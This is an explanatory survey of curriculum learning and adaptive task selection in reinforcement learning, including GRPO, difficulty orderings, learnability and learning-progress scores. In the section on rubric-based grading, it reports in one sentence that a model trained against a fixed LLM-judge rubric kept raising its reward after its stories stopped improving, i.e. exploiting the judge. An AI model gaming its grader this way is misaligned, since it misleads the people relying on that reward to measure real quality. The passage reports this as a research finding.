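# Automatic Curricula and Adaptive Task Distributions in Reinforcement Learning

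## What a curriculum changes in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by attempting tasks, receiving a score for each attempt, and shifting towards behaviour that scored well. A curriculum determines which tasks the program practises and when. It may be a fixed order set in advance by a person, usually from easy to hard, or a procedure that measures the program's results and uses them to pick, adjust or write the next tasks. Researchers first tried curricula on small networks and simple control problems, and now use them to train language models in mathematics, programming and computer use.

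*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with Quick Chess, a set of small games that introduces children to chess. The first game has only pawns on a five-by-five board. The next adds the king and the goal of keeping it alive, and further games add pieces and squares until the child plays full chess. The curriculum changes the practice that comes before full chess but leaves full chess itself unchanged. This practice helps only if skill carries over from one task to the next, which the field calls transfer. Transfer can also be negative, meaning that a badly chosen intermediate task can leave the learner worse at the final one.

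### Policy, reward and rollout

Suppose a language model working at a computer's command line is told to count the lines in a log file that contain the word "error" and write the number to a new file. The model is the *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, and its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) determine those probabilities. The model types a command, the computer returns the output, and this repeats until the model declares the task finished or runs out of turns. One complete attempt is a *rollout*. A *verifier*, a program that marks the result right or wrong, then compares the number in the new file with the correct count. The *reward* is 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg et al., 2026) trained models on thousands of command-line tasks with this kind of all-or-nothing reward and a limit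 of 16 turns per attempt.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the attempt. Here it equals the single reward at the end, whereas in a maze that gives a point per coin it would be the number of coins the model collects from that moment on. Because the policy assigns probabilities to actions, the same model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The model's solve rate on a task, written p, is the share of its attempts that succeed.

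### The training loop

Training with a curriculum repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the current task distribution, that is, the probabilities with which tasks come up for practice at that moment.
2. Let the policy attempt them, score the attempts and update the parameters.
3. Update the task distribution.

Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, writes one round as

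S_t ~ q_t,  θ_(t+1) = U(θ_t, S_t),  q_(t+1) = K(q_t, σ_t)

where q_t is the task distribution at step t, S_t the batch drawn from it, θ_t the parameters and U the whole business of generating, scoring and updating. K is the rule that revises the distribution, in this case from σ_t, the spread of the rewards that the batch has just produced. Ordinary training has no K, and q stays uniform over the pool. In a hand-made schedule, q changes with the clock. When K depends on the learner's own results, the sequence of distributions is an *autocurriculum*.

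*Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) defines the objective that K should maximise as the learner's performance on a set of target tasks after N steps of training. Practical methods can't measure this final performance during training, so they use a substitute they can compute immediately, such as learnability, p(1 − p), or regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the learner's current return.

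A curriculum can reorder the tasks in a pool, reweight them, or create new ones. Reordering changes only when each task comes up. For example, one baseline in *BOTS* (2025), a study of task selection for language models, sorts the pool once from easy to hard, using other models' success rates. Reweighting changes how often a task comes up, and a weight of zero drops it. Creation adds tasks to the pool, for example when a simulator builds a new maze layout or a language model writes a new programming exercise. Unlike reordering or reweighting tasks that people have already checked, creating tasks can introduce ones that are impossible or have a wrong answer key.

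### GRPO and groups without a signal

Many of the language-model experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an update rule that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how well an attempt should go, and judges each attempt against that prediction. GRPO does without the second network. It generates a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and judges each against the group's average. The *advantage* of rollout i, with reward r_i, is

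A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Take eight rollouts of which two are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation about 0.46, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.62 and each wrong one about −0.54. The update makes the text of the correct rollouts more probable and that of the wrong ones less so. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. Two further terms restrain the update: a clipping rule limits how strongly a single batch can push the policy, and a penalty (the KL penalty) discourages drift away from a reference model.

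If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The denominator is also zero, and implementations set the advantages to zero by convention. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the gradient is then exactly zero, so the prompt affects the policy only through the KL penalty, if the run uses one. Such a set of rollouts, called a *zero-variance group*, uses as much computation as any other group, but the model learns nothing about the task from it.

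How often this happens follows from the solve rate. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all G succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so a group has zero variance with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For G = 8, this is under 1% at p = 0.5, about 43% at p = 0.1, and about 85% at p = 0.02. The formula is symmetric, so a prompt the model solves 98% of the time wastes as many groups as one it solves 2% of the time.

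| Solve rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| 0.02 | 92.2% | 85.1% | 72.4% | 52.4% |

Real pools contain many prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. Koyluoglu let Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, attempt each of 37,970 competition-style mathematics problems eight times before any training. It failed all eight attempts on 34.3% of them and passed all eight on 17.1%, so about half of the pool gave no signal. Under uniform sampling, increasing the group size from four rollouts per prompt to 32 only halved the share of zero-variance groups during training, from 62% to 31%. For a prompt the model never solves (p = 0), no group size helps. The problem also comes largely from all-or-nothing rewards. On a research task where a judge gave partial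 credit, Koyluoglu found zero variance in only 1.1% of groups.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls GRPO a "natural curriculum", because only prompts with mixed results affect the update. This describes the gradient correctly, but it describes the compute used less well, since the model has already generated the useless rollouts by the time their advantages turn out to be zero. Portelas and colleagues exclude such by-products from "automatic curriculum learning", a term they reserve for mechanisms that explicitly optimise the choice of training data.

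### Learner feedback and outside checks

The solve rate and the reward spread are examples of *learner feedback*, which means measurements of the current learner's results that help to choose or write its next tasks. Learner feedback helps to show whether a task is useful to the model now. An *outside check* is evidence, independent of the model's own opinion, that a task is valid or an answer is correct. The standard example is running a program and looking at its output. A system can have either without the other, though accounts of self-improving systems often conflate them.

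*Endless Terminals* uses outside checks to select tasks, and no stage uses results from the models in training. A language model writes a task description along with hidden details of the correct result. The pipeline then builds an isolated computer environment, tests that the starting files are in place, and gives the model up to three rounds to repair a faulty build. It generates the tests that will mark the finished task and confirms that they fail before any work is done. Then o3, a strong OpenAI model, attempts the task 16 times, and the pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt passes. This filter removed about half of the candidates and left 3,255 tasks. A success by o3 shows that the tests can be passed, but it is weaker evidence that they match the written instruction.

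*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of one language model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger earns reward for problems at the edge of what the Solver can do, so the curriculum depends directly on the Solver's performance. However, the answer key comes from a majority vote over the Solver's own attempts, so if the Solver makes the same mistake in most of them, the mistake becomes the label. The method can still work for a time, and Huang and colleagues report a gain of 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks for a model with four billion parameters.

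*Absolute Zero* (2025) combines both kinds of feedback. One model proposes coding tasks and solves them, the reward for each proposal depends on the solver's results, and a code executor supplies the correct answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) points out that even with an executor, "verified" can mean two things. The check may be at the *data gate*, which decides which proposed tasks enter the training pool. In the paper's experiments, the gate runs each proposed program twice and admits it only if it executes and gives the same output both times. The check may also be in the reward, which compares the solver's answer with the executor's output. A system can have either check without the other, and the experiments switch them on and off separately.

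A system can keep the two kinds of feedback apart by design. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated phone apps from recordings of people using the real ones, then replays the recordings to test whether each simulation behaves as the original did. The learner's results influence which tasks the system composes only after this test, and they can never alter how an app behaves. Learner guidance raised success on the paper's benchmark from 56.9% to 61.1%. Because the replay test comes before the guidance, that difference is evidence about learner feedback rather than better checking.

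### Conditions of a fair comparison

The choice of baseline determines what a gain from a curriculum means. Comparing the curriculum with uniform sampling over the same pool shows whether selecting tasks helps at all. *BOTS* also compares against a fixed easy-to-hard order, which helps separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of ordering. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) also includes a learner trained only on the target task, since training on other tasks first is worthwhile only if it beats training on the target directly.

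Both sides of a comparison should have the same number of rollouts, counting those that never reach the update. Some methods generate a group of rollouts and discard it if its rewards have zero variance. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe, does this until the batch is full of groups with both successes and failures. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) notes that discarding a group does not recover the attempts already made, so it distinguishes the rollouts generated during a run, the data collected before the run, and the groups used in the update. In Koyluoglu's comparison, a DAPO run of 250 steps generated 34,280 rollouts, while the other methods generated 16,000 each. Koyluoglu's own method also sorts the pool by difficulty before training, which took 303,760 rollouts, about nineteen times as many as one of its training runs. Later runs can reuse the sorting, so the importance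 of these extra rollouts depends on the number of runs. Narvekar and colleagues found that most work on curricula did not count the resources used to build the curriculum.

Two methods that use the same number of rollouts can use different amounts of compute, because rollouts differ in length. *DAPO* argues that its extra sampling need not slow training much, because in a synchronised system most of the waiting is for a few very long answers anyway. A method can therefore look efficient in wall-clock time but wasteful in rollouts, so a reader needs both figures.

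Tuning is easier to overlook. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends giving the baseline at least as much care and compute as the new method, and stating the tuning budget. This matters for curricula because selecting prompts with mixed results makes the advantages larger in total, which changes the size of the update, so the learning rate that suits uniform sampling may not suit the curriculum. In one of Koyluoglu's settings, doubling the learning rate reduced uniform sampling's accuracy from 40.95% to 36.89%, a drop several times larger than the curriculum's average gain of 0.64 points. Which method does better also depends on how a step divides its rollouts, so an experimenter who tried only one setting could in good faith have reported that either one was better. Uniform sampling led by 0.33 points with four prompts and 16 attempts at each, while the curriculum led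 by 2.07 points with 32 prompts and four attempts at each.

Finally, the evaluation must use the same held-out tasks from the target distribution for every method. Training scores are unsuitable because they depend on which tasks the curriculum selects. If a method always selects problems with a solve rate near one half, its training score will stay near one half however much the model improves. A method that drifts towards easy problems will show a rising training score even if the model isn't improving.

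## Fixed orderings from easy to hard

In the oldest curricula, a teacher decides in advance which tasks are easy, and the learner practises those first. Animal trainers do this when they reward a rough approximation of a trick and then gradually demand more, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner called *shaping*. In 1985 Oliver Selfridge, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto tried shaping on a controller that learned to balance a pole on a cart, beginning with poles that were easier to balance.

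Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist, applied the idea to neural networks in 1993 under the name "starting small". He trained a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a memory of what came before, on a simple grammar. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Curriculum Learning* that his results suggested the network succeeded because it started with limited capacity that grew during training. Elman thought that infants' limited minds might help them learn language in the same way. In 1999, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut failed to confirm that starting small helps, which cast serious doubt on Elman's account. Ten years later, Krueger and Dayan found that shaping made a network learn faster, but that a network of fixed size trained this way ended up worse than one trained without a curriculum.

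### Bengio's definition of a curriculum

Bengio and colleagues named curriculum learning and defined it formally. Their experiments used supervised learning, with no rewards or rollouts, but the definition applies to any pool of examples or tasks.

Let P(z) be the probability of example z in the final training distribution, and let λ measure progress through the curriculum, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Each example has a weight W_λ(z) between 0 and 1, and the learner draws its examples from

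Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) P(z)

where ∝ means that the products are rescaled to sum to one. At λ = 1 every weight is 1, so Q_1 = P. The sequence counts as a curriculum if, for every ε > 0,

H(Q_λ) < H(Q_(λ+ε))  and  W_(λ+ε)(z) ≥ W_λ(z) for all z

H is the entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. As training goes on, the first condition makes the examples more varied, and the second prevents any example's weight from decreasing.

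Suppose a pool contains ten equally likely examples, two of them easy. If the curriculum starts by giving each easy example weight 1 and the rest weight 0, each easy example has probability 1/2 and the entropy is 1 bit. At the end, each of the ten examples has probability 1/10 and the entropy is 3.3 bits. The probability of each easy example falls, even though its weight never does, because the total weight grows.

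Neither condition depends on difficulty, so a sequence that starts with the eight hard examples and adds the two easy ones later also satisfies both. Bengio and colleagues left it to the teacher to decide what is easy. A schedule that uses one difficulty level at a time and drops it when moving to the next breaks the second condition, although most people would call it a curriculum.

Bengio and colleagues also proposed an explanation of why curricula might work. Training searches for parameters θ that make the error small, but a deep network's error has many local minima, points that no small step can improve. A *continuation method* uses a family of cost functions C_λ(θ), ranging from C_0, a heavily smoothed version that is easy to minimise, to C_1, the real objective. It minimises C_0 first, then gradually raises λ while keeping θ at a minimum of the current function. Because the smoothed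 version shows the broad shape of the problem, θ may end up in a good region of C_1, though nothing guarantees this. A curriculum also moves from an easier training objective to the real one, and they hypothesised that it can lead to better minima for the same reason. They also expected faster training, because the learner would waste less time on examples that are noisy or still too hard.

### The experiments of 2009

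In their first experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line, on 50 points from two overlapping clouds. They called a point "difficult" if it lay on the wrong side of the best possible line. Over 50 runs, training on easy points alone gave an average error of 16.3%, compared with 17.1% for training on a mix of easy and difficult points. Even the best line has an error of about 15.9% because the clouds overlap, so removing the difficult points eliminated roughly two thirds of the avoidable error. This shows that noisy examples can do harm, but the experiment involved no ordering, and filtering out those examples would be enough to get the benefit.

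The second experiment does test order. A perceptron, a simple classifier that adjusts its weights after each example, received 200 examples in which some inputs were irrelevant to the answer. In the easiest examples all the irrelevant inputs were zero, and in the hardest none were. Over 500 repetitions, easy-to-hard order gave a significantly lower final error than random order. Ranking examples by their distance from the true boundary between the classes gave the same result.

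For the third experiment they trained a network with three hidden layers to recognise rectangles, ellipses and triangles in small grey images. An easier training set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network trained first on the easy set and then on the full set, for up to 256 passes in total. With 20 random seeds for each setting, the best results came from the latest switch tested, after 128 passes. The researchers had tuned the learning rate and network size for the baseline without a curriculum, which favours the baseline. To check whether the curriculum helped only by supplying extra images, they also trained a network on both sets mixed together from the start. It did significantly worse than the curriculum, about as well as a switch after 16 passes. Because of this control, the experiment is the best evidence in the paper that timing matters.

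The last experiment trained a small language model on 631 million five-word windows from Wikipedia. The model had to score the correct last word of a window above other words. In its first pass it saw only windows containing just the 5,000 most common words, and each later pass added another 5,000 words, up to 20,000. The baseline used all 20,000 from the start. The curriculum overtook the baseline after about a billion updates, and the final average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without. If the logarithms are natural, that corresponds to a typical rank of about 16 instead of 17. The difference is statistically significant on 10,000 test windows, but the paper reports no repeated training runs.

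In all these experiments the pace of the curriculum was arbitrary. Bengio and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that a learner should concentrate on examples near the frontier of its abilities, neither too easy nor too hard, which would at least automate the pace. Most later adaptive methods are attempts to find that frontier.

### Tests against random order

Broader comparisons have found less benefit from fixed orders. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal et al., 2026) cites *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2021) among studies suggesting that no curriculum reliably beats random order. *Level Up* (Inamdar, Anderson et al., 2026) concludes from the literature that curricula help mainly when data are scarce or noisy. It also points to the BabyLM challenge, in which researchers train language models in ways inspired by child development. Many entrants tried curricula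 that failed to beat the baseline.

Mordig and colleagues generated three kinds of reasoning problems that ought to suit a curriculum, because a hard problem is an easy one with more steps. In the first kind, each sentence gives a person's quantity relative to the previous person's, and the difficulty is the number of steps in the chain. In the second, the model adds up a list of quantities, and the difficulty is the length of the list. The third is knights-and-knaves puzzles, where the solver works out which characters always lie, and the difficulty is the number of characters. The models trained on the lower levels and were tested on higher levels they had never seen.

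The study compared uniform random sampling with four schedules:

- one level at a time, from easy to hard;
- one level at a time, from hard to easy;
- the easiest level first, with harder levels added to it;
- the hardest level first, with easier levels added to it.

All the schedules had the same number of updates. The third and fourth are both curricula by Bengio's definition, despite the fourth's direction. No schedule consistently beat random sampling, either with GRPO or with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. The table shows GRPO results on the hardest test levels, with the first schedule in the easy-to-hard column.

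| Problems | Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 11–18 steps | Llama3.2-1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| | Llama3.2-3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Sums of 16–19 quantities | Llama3.2-1B | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| | Llama3.2-3B | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 51% | 59% | 58% |

With 128 test problems at each level, differences of one or two points are within sampling error, while training raised scores by as much as 77 points. Mordig and colleagues calculated error bars by resampling the test results and do not report how many training seeds they used. They also compared the models mainly at the end of training, so a curriculum that sped up learning but led to the same final score would show no advantage.

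Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, found larger differences, but in no consistent direction. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, sorting the problems from easy to hard and from hard to easy by each of ten measures of difficulty. They compared each order with a shuffled baseline on five benchmarks. When they sorted by number of reasoning steps, Llama3.1-8B scored 70.9% on grade-school word problems with the hard ones first, 60.4% with the easy ones first and 62.5% with shuffling. Gemma3-4B, however, scored 25.8% on competition problems with the easy ones first, 19.5% with the hard ones first and 21.7% with shuffling. Jia and colleagues conclude that the best direction depends on the model and the task.

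The results could also simply reflect large variation between individual runs. Each score is based on 512 problems, so the choice of problems alone gives it a standard error of about two points, and the paper reports no repeated runs. It also tests a second version of each curriculum, which divides the problems into three tiers and shuffles within each tier. This keeps the broad order, so the results should be similar. But when Gemma3-4B started with the problems on which its answers varied most, it scored 36.7% on one benchmark with the strict order and 25.8% with the tiers. This 11-point gap is as large as the one between easy-first and hard-first in the Llama example.

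The measure of variability in that case is p(1 − p), the learnability of the problem for the model before fine-tuning. Starting with high-learnability problems beat ending with them in 12 of 15 pairings of model and benchmark. Five of the 12 wins come from Mistral-7B, but its scores for the low-learnability-first order are identical on all five benchmarks to its scores for an order based on solve rate, which suggests a copying error. Without Mistral-7B, starting with high-learnability problems won in 7 of 10 pairings, and 10 pairings are too few to establish which order is better.

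### Cases where order changed the result

The clearest effect of order in language-model training comes from *ReOrder-OPD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which sorted prompts by how likely a teacher model was to correctly finish a student model's partial answers, rather than by difficulty. The paper studied on-policy distillation, in which a small student writes an answer and a stronger teacher supplies, at each word, the probabilities it would have given to the possible next words. This guidance is of little use if the student has already made mistakes so serious that the teacher could not finish the answer correctly either. Zhu and colleagues therefore estimated the teacher's probability of success, which they called the prompt's *reliability*, by cutting 16 student attempts at five points each and letting the teacher continue 16 times from every cut, for a total of 1,280 continuations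 per prompt.

With a pool of about 1,000 prompts, the same number of updates and three seeds for each order, the average scores on two recent years of the AIME, a school mathematics contest, were:

- 27.0% with the most reliable prompts first;
- 25.1% in random order;
- 23.1% with the least reliable prompts first.

The most-reliable-first order beat random order on all three seeds, and the standard deviations across seeds were about one point. It also beat an easy-to-hard order based on the dataset's own difficulty labels. Order can matter here because the student model trains on text it generates itself. Each update changes the model that responds to the next prompt, so good early guidance also improves later responses.

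Measuring reliability so thoroughly takes a lot of compute, so for practical use the researchers scored each prompt by how much one student attempt overlaps with correct teacher solutions. With this score, the ordered run beat the random one in all 15 pairings of five students and three seeds, by an average of 1.1 to 2.6 points per student. Both runs used the same number of updates, but the comparison doesn't count the compute used for scoring, which includes generating 16 teacher solutions per prompt.

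In a video-game experiment, a random order at its best matched the designers' order but was less reliable. Ponnock and Ho (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*, split the game's first level into six segments and rearranged them. They used a Monte Carlo learner, which updates its estimates only when an attempt ends.

| Order of segments | Training runs | Average win rate | Runs that failed |
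|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 94.7% | 0 |
| Ten random orders | 50 | 89.0% | 1 |
| Reversed | 10 | 48.5% | 4 |

The best of the random orders reached 95.2%, slightly above the original, while the worst reached 64.5%. The original order reached an 80% win rate after about 3,500 attempts, compared with about 4,100 for the random orders. Ponnock and Ho attribute the faster learning to the open ground at the start, which lets the learner survive long enough to learn about the later segments.

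Reversing the order clearly does damage, but it is less certain that the original order is more reliable than the random ones. A learner that fails in 2% of runs would still complete ten runs without a failure about 82% of the time, and nine of the ten random orders had no failures either, in five runs each. The experiment also differs from a training curriculum because the segments are arranged in space and every attempt starts at the first one, so rearranging them changes the final task as well as the order in which the learner meets the segments.

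### Schedules over grading criteria

A schedule can also keep the same tasks but change how they are graded. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) did this for creative writing and health advice, where no program can check whether an answer is correct. In such domains, a language model often acts as the judge and grades answers against a rubric, a list of criteria. The paper found that with a fixed rubric, the training reward kept rising after the stories stopped improving, a sign that the model being trained was exploiting the judge.

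Their method starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. For each criterion, a frozen copy of the original model compares the rollouts for a prompt in pairs, and a rollout's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. When k criteria are active and k is greater than 1, the weights are

w = 1/2 for the newest criterion,  w = 1/(2(k − 1)) for each earlier one

With five criteria, the newest counts for 50% of the reward and each of the others for 12.5%. The large weight gives the new criterion a noticeable effect on the reward straight away, and the weight on the earlier criteria discourages the model from forgetting them.

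On a fiction benchmark, the trained four-billion-parameter model beat its original version in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for a model trained with a fixed rubric. It kept improving beyond 1,000 steps, whereas the fixed-rubric runs levelled off within a few hundred. Human readers preferred its stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons, which matters because the judge during training was a copy of the model. The new method also replaces absolute scores with pairwise ones, so the comparison with the fixed rubric doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the schedule.

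### Difficulty depends on the learner

How hard a problem is depends partly on the model attempting it, which a fixed difficulty label doesn't take into account. In Mordig and colleagues' data, Llama3.2-1B solved 5% of the sums with nine quantities before training, while Qwen3-1.7B solved 97%. A schedule that introduces "level 9" at a certain step would give the first model problems it nearly always fails and the second model problems it has almost mastered.

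Inamdar and colleagues define difficulty by means of other models. They arrange a series of models M_0, M_1, …, M_n from weakest to strongest and record which problems each one solves. A problem p is *transitional* at level τ if

M_i fails p for every i < τ,  and  M_i solves p for every i ≥ τ

The series can consist of models of different sizes, successive checkpoints of one model, or one model prompted with different numbers of worked examples. If the third model solves a problem, the fourth fails it and the fifth solves it, the problem is not transitional, because the third model may have succeeded by luck or by a shortcut.

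In chess, they used Maia-2, a model that imitates human players at a chosen rating. They collected puzzles at nine levels, from 1100 to 1900, and found that conventional measures of difficulty follow these levels only loosely. The average human rating of the transitional puzzles rose by only about 120 points across the nine levels, from 1525 to 1646, and the number of legal moves hardly changed. Sorting the puzzles by either measure would therefore mix up the levels.

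They then trained Maia-2 at each strength on puzzles from one level at a time, with ten runs for each combination. Puzzles from the level just above the model's own almost always improved its performance on that next level the most. This fits the 2009 proposal to train at the frontier, and it means that the best puzzle for one version of the model can be a poor choice for another.

Order also mattered in these experiments. Training on the same transitional problems worked best in rising order of level, less well in random order, and worst in falling order. This held in chess and in most of the grade-school mathematics tests. However, some of the advantage over ordinary training comes from selecting these problems. When the levels came from one model given different numbers of worked examples, rising order led by a smaller margin, and the transitional problems seemed to be good training material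 in general.

Transitional labels suit a particular learner better than human labels do, but they are fixed before training begins, while the learner changes. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the gain from the initial order consequently shrank from 3.3 points with 1,000 prompts to 1.2 points with 17,000, where training lasted about four times as many updates. In the larger setting, they also rescored the remaining prompts three times during the run. This raised the smallest student's score from 28.0% to 28.8%, compared with 26.9% for random order. The two larger students also improved, but each result comes from a single seed.

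## Scoring tasks by what the learner can gain from them

Fixed difficulty labels go out of date as the learner improves, so an adaptive curriculum recomputes a score for each task during training and favours the tasks that score highest. Each score is a proxy for how much the learner would improve by practising the task now, and different proxies favour different tasks.

Suppose a pool contains five tasks, four of them programming exercises. The first exercise is impossible because its tests contradict each other. The model has just begun to solve the second, solves the third half the time, and has mastered the fourth. The fifth task is predicting the toss of a fair coin, which no one can learn to do. In the table, p is the model's current solve rate and p* is the best solve rate that any learner could reach.

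| | Impossible | Newly learnable | Half solved | Mastered | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate 100 steps ago | 0 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Solve rate now, p | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Best possible, p* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Error, 1 − p | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Learnability, p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Learnability with known ceiling, p(p* − p) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 |
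| Learning progress, change in p | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret, p* − p | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 |

### Raw error

When tasks are scored by error, the learner practises whatever it fails at most. Impossible exercises come first, and predicting a coin toss ranks as highly as a half-solved exercise, even though practice cannot improve the learner's predictions. Portelas and colleagues describe the same flaw in curiosity-driven exploration, where a learner earns extra reward for situations it predicts badly. Random events keep attracting the learner because they stay unpredictable. Researchers call this the TV problem.

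Error-based sampling can leave a learner practising mostly tasks it never solves, so it earns almost no reward to learn from. *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) included this method as a baseline. In one environment the learner steered a point mass through a gate, and in another it rearranged a grid with simple commands. After a million training steps, error-based sampling had an average reward of 0.01 in both, while uniform sampling had 0.36 in the first and 0.64 in the second.

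Scoring tasks by error can work if the impossible tasks are removed first. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) used 1 − p to choose levels for a simulated robot navigating around obstacles. This score did as well as the paper's own method when every level was solvable, but it performed poorly when the pool could include unsolvable levels.

### Solve rate near a target, and learnability

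A simple way to avoid both extremes is to choose tasks whose solve rate lies in a middle band, such as 10% to 90%. *SPEED-RL* (2025) explains that noise dominates the gradient estimate when the solve rate is near 0% or 100%. But someone has to choose the limits of the band, and Tzannetos and colleagues point out that the right limits depend on the domain and the learner's progress.

Learnability, p(1 − p), needs no limits. It is zero at both extremes and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Rutherford and colleagues give three justifications for it:

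- p is the chance of a success from which to learn, and 1 − p is the room left to improve, so their product is a rough expected improvement.
- In a simple setting that Tzannetos and colleagues analysed, choosing the task with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at each step.
- p(1 − p) is the variance of a coin flip that comes up heads with probability p, so it measures how inconsistent the learner's results are, and GRPO learns only from groups with mixed results.

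The second justification depends on strong assumptions. Each task is a single choice between two actions, one of which succeeds with probability p* while the other always fails. Practising a task changes only the parameters for that task. The learner uses REINFORCE, a basic update rule that makes an action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. An attempt therefore changes the parameters only if it succeeds, which happens with probability p. The size of the change is proportional to the probability that the learner still gives to the useless action, which is 1 − p/p*. With learning rate η, the expected movement towards the best parameters is

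2η · p · (1 − p/p*)

If p* = 1 for every task, this is 2η times the learnability. For the coin toss, p equals p*, so the expected gain is zero even though the learnability is at its maximum. Tzannetos and colleagues propose the score p(p* − p), which also gives the coin toss zero. It differs from the theorem by a factor of p*, so the two are guaranteed to rank tasks identically only if p* is the same for every task. In their experiments they did not know p* and set it to 1 for every task, which would again give a coin toss the maximum score. Rutherford and colleagues therefore use learnability only for deterministic tasks that end in success or failure.

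The assumption that tasks are independent is also a poor fit for curricula, which people use because practice on one task helps with another. Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drop it for a learner with a single target task. The expected gain on the target from practising task c is then approximately

η · ⟨g(c), g(target)⟩

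where g is the gradient, the direction in which the parameters should move to improve at a task, and the brackets are the inner product, which is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. A half-solved task whose gradient is at right angles to the target's is worth nothing for the target, whatever its learnability.

In the 2023 experiments, learnability-based sampling raised the average reward in the point-mass environment to 0.84, compared with 0.36 for uniform sampling. However, it used 17.4 million environment steps, because estimating the solve rates took many extra attempts, while uniform sampling used one million. Another version took its estimates from the network that PPO already trains to predict returns. It needed no extra steps and reached 0.71. In the grid environment, this version scored 0.71 and uniform sampling scored 0.64, with overlapping error bars.

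For language models, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, derive an upper limit on the improvement. A small gradient step raises the expected reward J by about β‖∇J‖², where β is the learning rate. If certain terms in the gradient are uncorrelated, then

‖∇J‖² ≤ F · p(1 − p)

where F depends on how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities of the model's answers. Unless F is very large, low learnability means a small improvement, but high learnability does not guarantee a large one.

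The limit applies to update rules that subtract the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide, and Foster and colleagues note that this removes the dependence on p. The squared advantages in a mixed group average about 1 whether one rollout succeeded or half did. The average absolute advantage still depends on p, and *Actor-Curator* (2026) shows that it equals 2√(p(1 − p)). This formula ranks tasks in the same order as learnability, p(1 − p), but gives different sampling weights. If tasks are sampled in proportion to their score, the newly learnable exercise comes up 36% as often as the half-solved one under learnability, and 60% as often under the square root.

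### Learning progress

Learning progress measures how fast performance on a task is changing, whatever its current level. If P_t(m) is the performance on task m at step t, the progress over the last n steps is

LP(m) = P_t(m) − P_(t−n)(m)

This measure ranks the newly learnable exercise first and gives the coin toss zero, even if no one knows the highest achievable score on the coin toss. Portelas and colleagues name this as an advantage over targeting intermediate difficulty, because a task can have a middling score that never improves.

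Two papers from 2017 treated the choice of task as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines has to try them to find out which pays best, while playing the best one as often as possible. In a curriculum, the machines are tasks and the payout is the learner's progress. The payouts change as the learner improves, so the algorithm has to keep trying every task.

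Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks with supervised learning. At each step their bandit drew a task, the network trained on a batch from it, and the bandit raised or lowered the task's weight according to the progress per unit of processing time. One draw in twenty was uniformly random. Their simplest measure of progress was *prediction gain*, the fall in the loss L on batch x when training changes the parameters from θ to θ′:

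L(x, θ) − L(x, θ′)

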